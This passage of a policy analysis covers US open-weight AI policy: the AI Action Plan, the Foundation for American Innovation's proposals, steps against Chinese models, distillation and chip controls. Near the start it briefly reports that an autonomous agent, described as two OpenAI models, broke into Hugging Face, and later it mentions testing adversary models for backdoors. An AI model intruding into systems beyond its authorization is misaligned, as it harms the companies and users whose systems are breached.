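Hammond's warning about defensive tools looked prescient in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. It tried closed models first, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

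Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the attackers were two of OpenAI's own models. Open weights therefore added nothing to the attack and helped with the recovery. But this was an accident inside a lab, so we can learn little from it about what criminals will do with open models.

Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later added the company to its trusted access program for cyber defense, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Programs like this could prevent refusals for defenders who sign up before an attack, but those defenders would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company.

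### Screening DNA orders

AISI cautions that its cyber results can't be applied to other capabilities, so the lag in biology could be different. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting lab work. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that AI is helping non-experts succeed at lab work they once couldn't have done.

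A lag of this length is much less useful against a biological attack. Even the first Covid vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to US authorization. Defenses against an engineered pathogen need to be in place before a dangerous model is available.

In 2026, Zach Graves, Dean Ball and Josh Wentzel, another senior fellow at FAI, led an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for orders of synthetic DNA and similar material. The chief executives of major AI labs signed it, warning that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons.

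In screening, the supplier typically checks whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This works equally well whether the customer got help from Claude, Kimi or a textbook, and removing a model's refusals doesn't weaken it. Screening also puts the burden on DNA suppliers, so AI executives may have found the letter easier to sign.

An American law would not bind foreign suppliers, and it would do nothing about cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer and an internet connection. But of the answers FAI's writers give, this one depends least on how far behind open models are.

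### When the weights are already public

Hammond's plan is much more vulnerable to that problem. The federal government can monitor Anthropic and OpenAI closely, but if Z.ai publishes an equally capable model a few months later, anyone can use it without supervision. Hammond expected this gap to grow, but AISI found that it had narrowed.

The best reply is that overseeing closed models still gives officials time to prepare. If they see a new hacking ability in a closed model in January, they have until at least May to warn software companies and hospitals, wherever the open version comes from. Banning American open models would give them little extra time while the strongest open models are Chinese. The chip controls Hammond supports might give them more, if they slow Chinese training.

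This reply is fairly convincing for browsers and other software that companies can update quickly. It is much weaker for old hospital equipment or a DNA screening law, because neither could be ready by August if the warning came in January.

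## Does the AI Action Plan reflect these views, and has the government kept to it?

The AI Action Plan endorses American open models for much the same reasons Dean Ball gave in January 2025, but most of the help it offers them is not in FAI's submission to the White House. The Trump administration has mostly kept to the plan. It has left American developers free to publish weights, and as of mid-October 2026 it had not banned Chinese open models, although officials had twice considered ways to drive them out of the American market.

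### What the plan offers open models

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, devotes about a page to open models and gives three practical reasons for supporting them. Startups can adapt an open model without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use one with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. Academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. However, the section doesn't encourage developers to release training data.

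The White House also made the strategic argument that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so it wanted America to have leading ones "founded on American values."

The main policy commitment is modest. The plan leaves whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer," so Anthropic can keep Claude closed and Meta can publish Llama. The government's role is to create a supportive environment for open models. The section sets no capability level at which the government would reconsider this approach.

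Five recommended actions follow:

1. Develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can get it without long contracts.
2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a program led by the National Science Foundation.
3. Turn that pilot into a lasting operation that serves more researchers.
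4. Publish a new national strategy for AI research and development.
5. Have the National Telecommunications and Information Administration bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The first is the most unusual. Suppose a startup needs a thousand chips for six weeks, but the large cloud companies want a much longer contract. In a spot market it could buy six weeks of someone else's unused computing, and in a forward market it could fix the price of computing it will need next spring.

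None of these actions pays anyone to train or release an open model. Cheaper computing would help a startup with a closed model just as much. The section contains nothing like the federally funded data center that people had lobbied Ball for. The fifth action doesn't specify American models, so a small business that took the advice in 2026 might well have picked a Chinese model such as Qwen.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House gave CAISI two instructions about Chinese models. CAISI should test them for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate. It should also look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behavior that a particular input can trigger) in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy, and track how capable and widely used those systems are. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 carried out part of the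 second instruction, but they measured how much a model could help a hacker, not whether it might act against the company running it.

### How the plan compares with FAI's proposals

FAI submitted its own proposals, *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), on March 14, 2025, during the public comment period for the plan. Samuel Hammond probably wrote the submission. Its author later called oversight of the top AI labs "my primary recommendation," which fits what Hammond had argued since 2024.

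The submission proposed "Open Source Diplomacy." The US AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed CAISI, would inspect the training code and data of American open-weight models for backdoors and contamination. The institute could then vouch for the models to foreign buyers, and the 280 members of its consortium would act as "de facto embassies" for AI built to American standards.

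| Proposal | FAI writers before July 2025 | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Test Chinese open models | Submission | Yes, in more detail |
| Promote American open models abroad | Ball and the submission | Partly: export packages include models, but there is no certification of open ones |
| Use federal purchasing to promote open-source AI | Submission | No |
| Reduce the legal risk of releasing weights | Ball | Only indirectly, through a review of Federal Trade Commission cases |
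| Require labs to disclose work on dangerous capabilities | Submission | No: CAISI tests models in partnership with developers |
| Create a market for computing power | Not in the submission | Yes |
| Expand the national research resource | Not in the submission | Yes |
| Help small firms adopt open models | Not in the submission | Yes |

The plan's reasons resemble Ball's January essay more closely than its actions resemble the submission. The plan includes his points about sensitive government data and influence abroad, in more general terms, but omits his suggestion that Washington deal with the legal risks of publishing older models.

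The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed the plan the day after it came out. In it, the submission's author wrote that the plan's treatment of open models "parallels my recommendations" on procurement and open source diplomacy. This is generous, because the White House did want to export American AI but did not adopt the procurement reform or the audits. The piece also credited Trump with reversing the Biden administration's "hostility" to open models, although Biden's Commerce Department had recommended in July 2024 against restricting them.

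The post still called for more oversight. It said AI labs had been good about sharing information voluntarily, but that omitting or delaying it "shouldn't even be an option."

### Did FAI influence the plan?

Ball's role is the best evidence that FAI influenced the plan. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* article, he was its primary staff drafter at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Michael Kratsios, who ran that office and had sat on FAI's board, signed the plan along with David Sacks and Marco Rubio. So at least one person with ties to FAI worked directly on the text. But a staff drafter also writes down what his superiors want, and Ball's main job until that April had been at Mercatus rather than FAI.

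The public comments make it harder to credit FAI as an organization, because other organizations also supported open-source AI. The White House received 10,068 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative, which had asked for support for open-source AI in its own. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reported that companies and research bodies had praised open-source AI. Hugging Face's *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) argued for open models, as did the research institute Ai2 (2025).

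Some of these comments match the plan better than FAI's does. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, called for American leadership in open-source AI and for the government to evaluate both American and adversary models. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, wanted the administration to formalize the National AI Research Resource, which FAI's submission didn't mention.

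When dozens of groups ask for the same thing, its appearance in the plan is weak evidence that any one of them influenced it. An unusual proposal would be better evidence, but the plan left out FAI's proposal for auditing American open models. It came closer to FAI's submission on chips. FAI asked for a study of technology that verifies a chip's location by measuring signal delays, and the White House said it would explore location verification. Other groups were also interested in that idea.

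Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from American openness. This suggests someone inside the administration argued for it. Ball is an obvious candidate, but so is Sacks, who has long warned against rules that protect the largest labs from competition. Ball probably shaped how the plan makes the case for open models, but there is little sign that FAI's submission shaped what the government promised to do about them.

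### The first attempts to restrict Chinese models

The Commerce Department circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models in the same summer that the White House published the plan, according to anonymous sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. They said officials considered three other ideas in 2025. Commerce could put Chinese labs on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could issue a warning about the labs. Or the president could order that American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all four proposals.

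These measures don't contradict the plan's wording, since the White House had promised American open models, not access to Chinese ones. But they fit less well with the plan's reasons for supporting open models, because a startup that wants to avoid depending on a closed provider, or a hospital that can't send its records to one, benefits as much from Qwen as from Llama.

None of the four could take back weights that people had already downloaded, so each would have had to take effect through the companies and institutions that use them.

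American companies generally need a license to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List. Axios' source said listing the Chinese labs would effectively cut off US access to their models. This is less clear for models that are free to download, because the list mainly governs what Americans send out. Listing Moonshot would matter more for K3, because larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement and few would want to negotiate with a blacklisted company.

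**Supply-chain rules.** The Commerce Department can block foreign technology it considers a threat to American systems. In 2024 it used such powers to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working. A rule against using Chinese weights could still make large companies delete them, because they have lawyers and auditors, but it would be very hard to enforce against individuals.

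If hosts were liable for the security of the models they offer, many would probably drop Chinese models, because no one can really guarantee that a model is secure. This would affect the largest models most, since most users of a model like K3 have to rent it from a host. People running a small Qwen model on a laptop would be unaffected.

An official **security warning** makes companies' security teams and insurers nervous without banning anything, so it can affect models a company already has. It is also the easiest tool to misuse, because an agency can issue a vague warning without proving that a model is dangerous.

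The government can also use procurement rules to exclude products built on Chinese models. A company like Harvey would then have to choose between its K3-based model and its federal customers. Some contractors would probably drop Chinese models altogether to avoid keeping two versions of a product.

All five would reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models. They would do very little about misuse, because criminals such as ransomware gangs don't seek federal contracts and can run their copies of a model abroad.

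### The revival in July 2026

Kimi K3 revived these ideas. By then Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Axios named as a key voice against restrictions, had left, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence. One of Axios' sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Another said that leading AI labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with ideas for banning open-source models. This serious accusation comes from a single anonymous source. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he personally had not discussed banning Chinese open models with anyone in the administration.

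On July 24, technology companies and industry groups published their letter defending open weights. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported 32 signatories, including OpenAI, in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). An earlier count, from before OpenAI joined, was 25.

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also thought relying on a few closed models was unsafe because it creates single points of failure. This part of the letter closely resembles what Hammond wrote about defensive tools in 2024.

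They also asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful copying. The administration made almost the same distinction that week, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but said that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal American technology was unacceptable. Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way.

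The letter's signatories and the White House differed mainly on the remedy. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial measures, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that crossed into theft. Sanctions could go further than the Entity List by barring Americans from paying Moonshot or signing contracts with it.

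It is also unclear who decides what counts as theft. Axios included violations of American companies' terms among the signs of illegitimate distillation. If breaking those terms is enough, OpenAI and Anthropic can partly decide this themselves, because they write the terms.

### What FAI's people did

Ball's posts are the best-documented contribution to the July dispute from anyone affiliated with FAI, though he worked for OpenAI by then. His prediction that agencies would issue vague warnings about Chinese models seems less speculative after Axios' report. He was in the White House for four months of 2025, the year officials considered such a warning, so he may have been describing an idea he had already seen.

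It is not clear what Hammond, Levine or Hogg thought of the July proposals. Xinhua named 13 signatories of the industry letter. FAI is not one of them, but it could be among the 19 that Xinhua did not name.

FAI staff had worked on related policies that spring. Daniel King gave technical help on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). Levine, Hammond, Hogg and three colleagues also commented on proposed contract terms for federal AI purchases. They objected that the government was trying to solve too many problems with one clause, regardless of how an agency would use the AI or how risky it was. This work suggests that FAI staff were comfortable with action against unauthorized distillation and warier of broad purchasing rules,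 but neither position shows whether they would restrict Chinese weights.

### From threats to chip controls

By October 15, the administration had not put any Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Zhou described a mix of procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American competitors.

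Anthropic supplied some of the technical defenses. In October it reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities and stopped users from altering conversation history, which makes it harder to collect the model's reasoning for training. This defense can slow the development of the next Chinese model without restricting access to existing ones.

The administration also kept to the principle that developers decide how to release their models. In the second quarter of 2026, the White House set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to review a frontier model before release, and it expressly declined to require a license. Review before release is especially useful for open weights because developers can't recall them, but a company that wants to release quickly can skip it.

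The government acted most firmly on chips. On November 16, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). FAI's submission had asked for this twenty months earlier, and so had David Cowan in his article on Nvidia. That does not show that either influenced the rule, because the submission itself credited the idea to a bill by Representative Michael Lawler.

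Khawam (2026) had argued in September, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that export controls still work after developers publish weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is a plausible one, because a lab needs it for every new model. The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That loss would delay the successors to K3, which would itself still be available.

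### A safe harbor for American developers

Slowing Chinese labs does not give Harvey an American model to use instead. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a safe harbor for open weights, meaning a rule that protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. Under a safe harbor in American copyright law, for example, websites generally don't owe damages for infringing material their users upload if they take it down when the owner complains.

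Takedowns don't work for open weights, so a sensible safe harbor would have to depend on what the developer did before release. Congress might, for example, protect developers who had tested a model for hacking and biological capabilities and shared the results with CAISI. Those developers would then have a defense in court if a criminal misused a modified copy.

This is closer to what Ball asked for in January 2025 than anything in the Action Plan. It also wouldn't restrict Chinese models, so American companies could keep using Kimi and Qwen while they waited for something better. But it shifts some of the losses from a bad release to the victims. A hospital attacked with a modified model might be unable to find the attacker and have nobody else to sue.

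A safe harbor would also work only if legal risk is what keeps American labs from publishing, and Ball was guessing when he said it was part of the reason. Protection from lawsuits would not replace the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would lose by giving away a good model. It might therefore get them to release older models, or encourage companies like Nvidia, without producing an American rival to K3.
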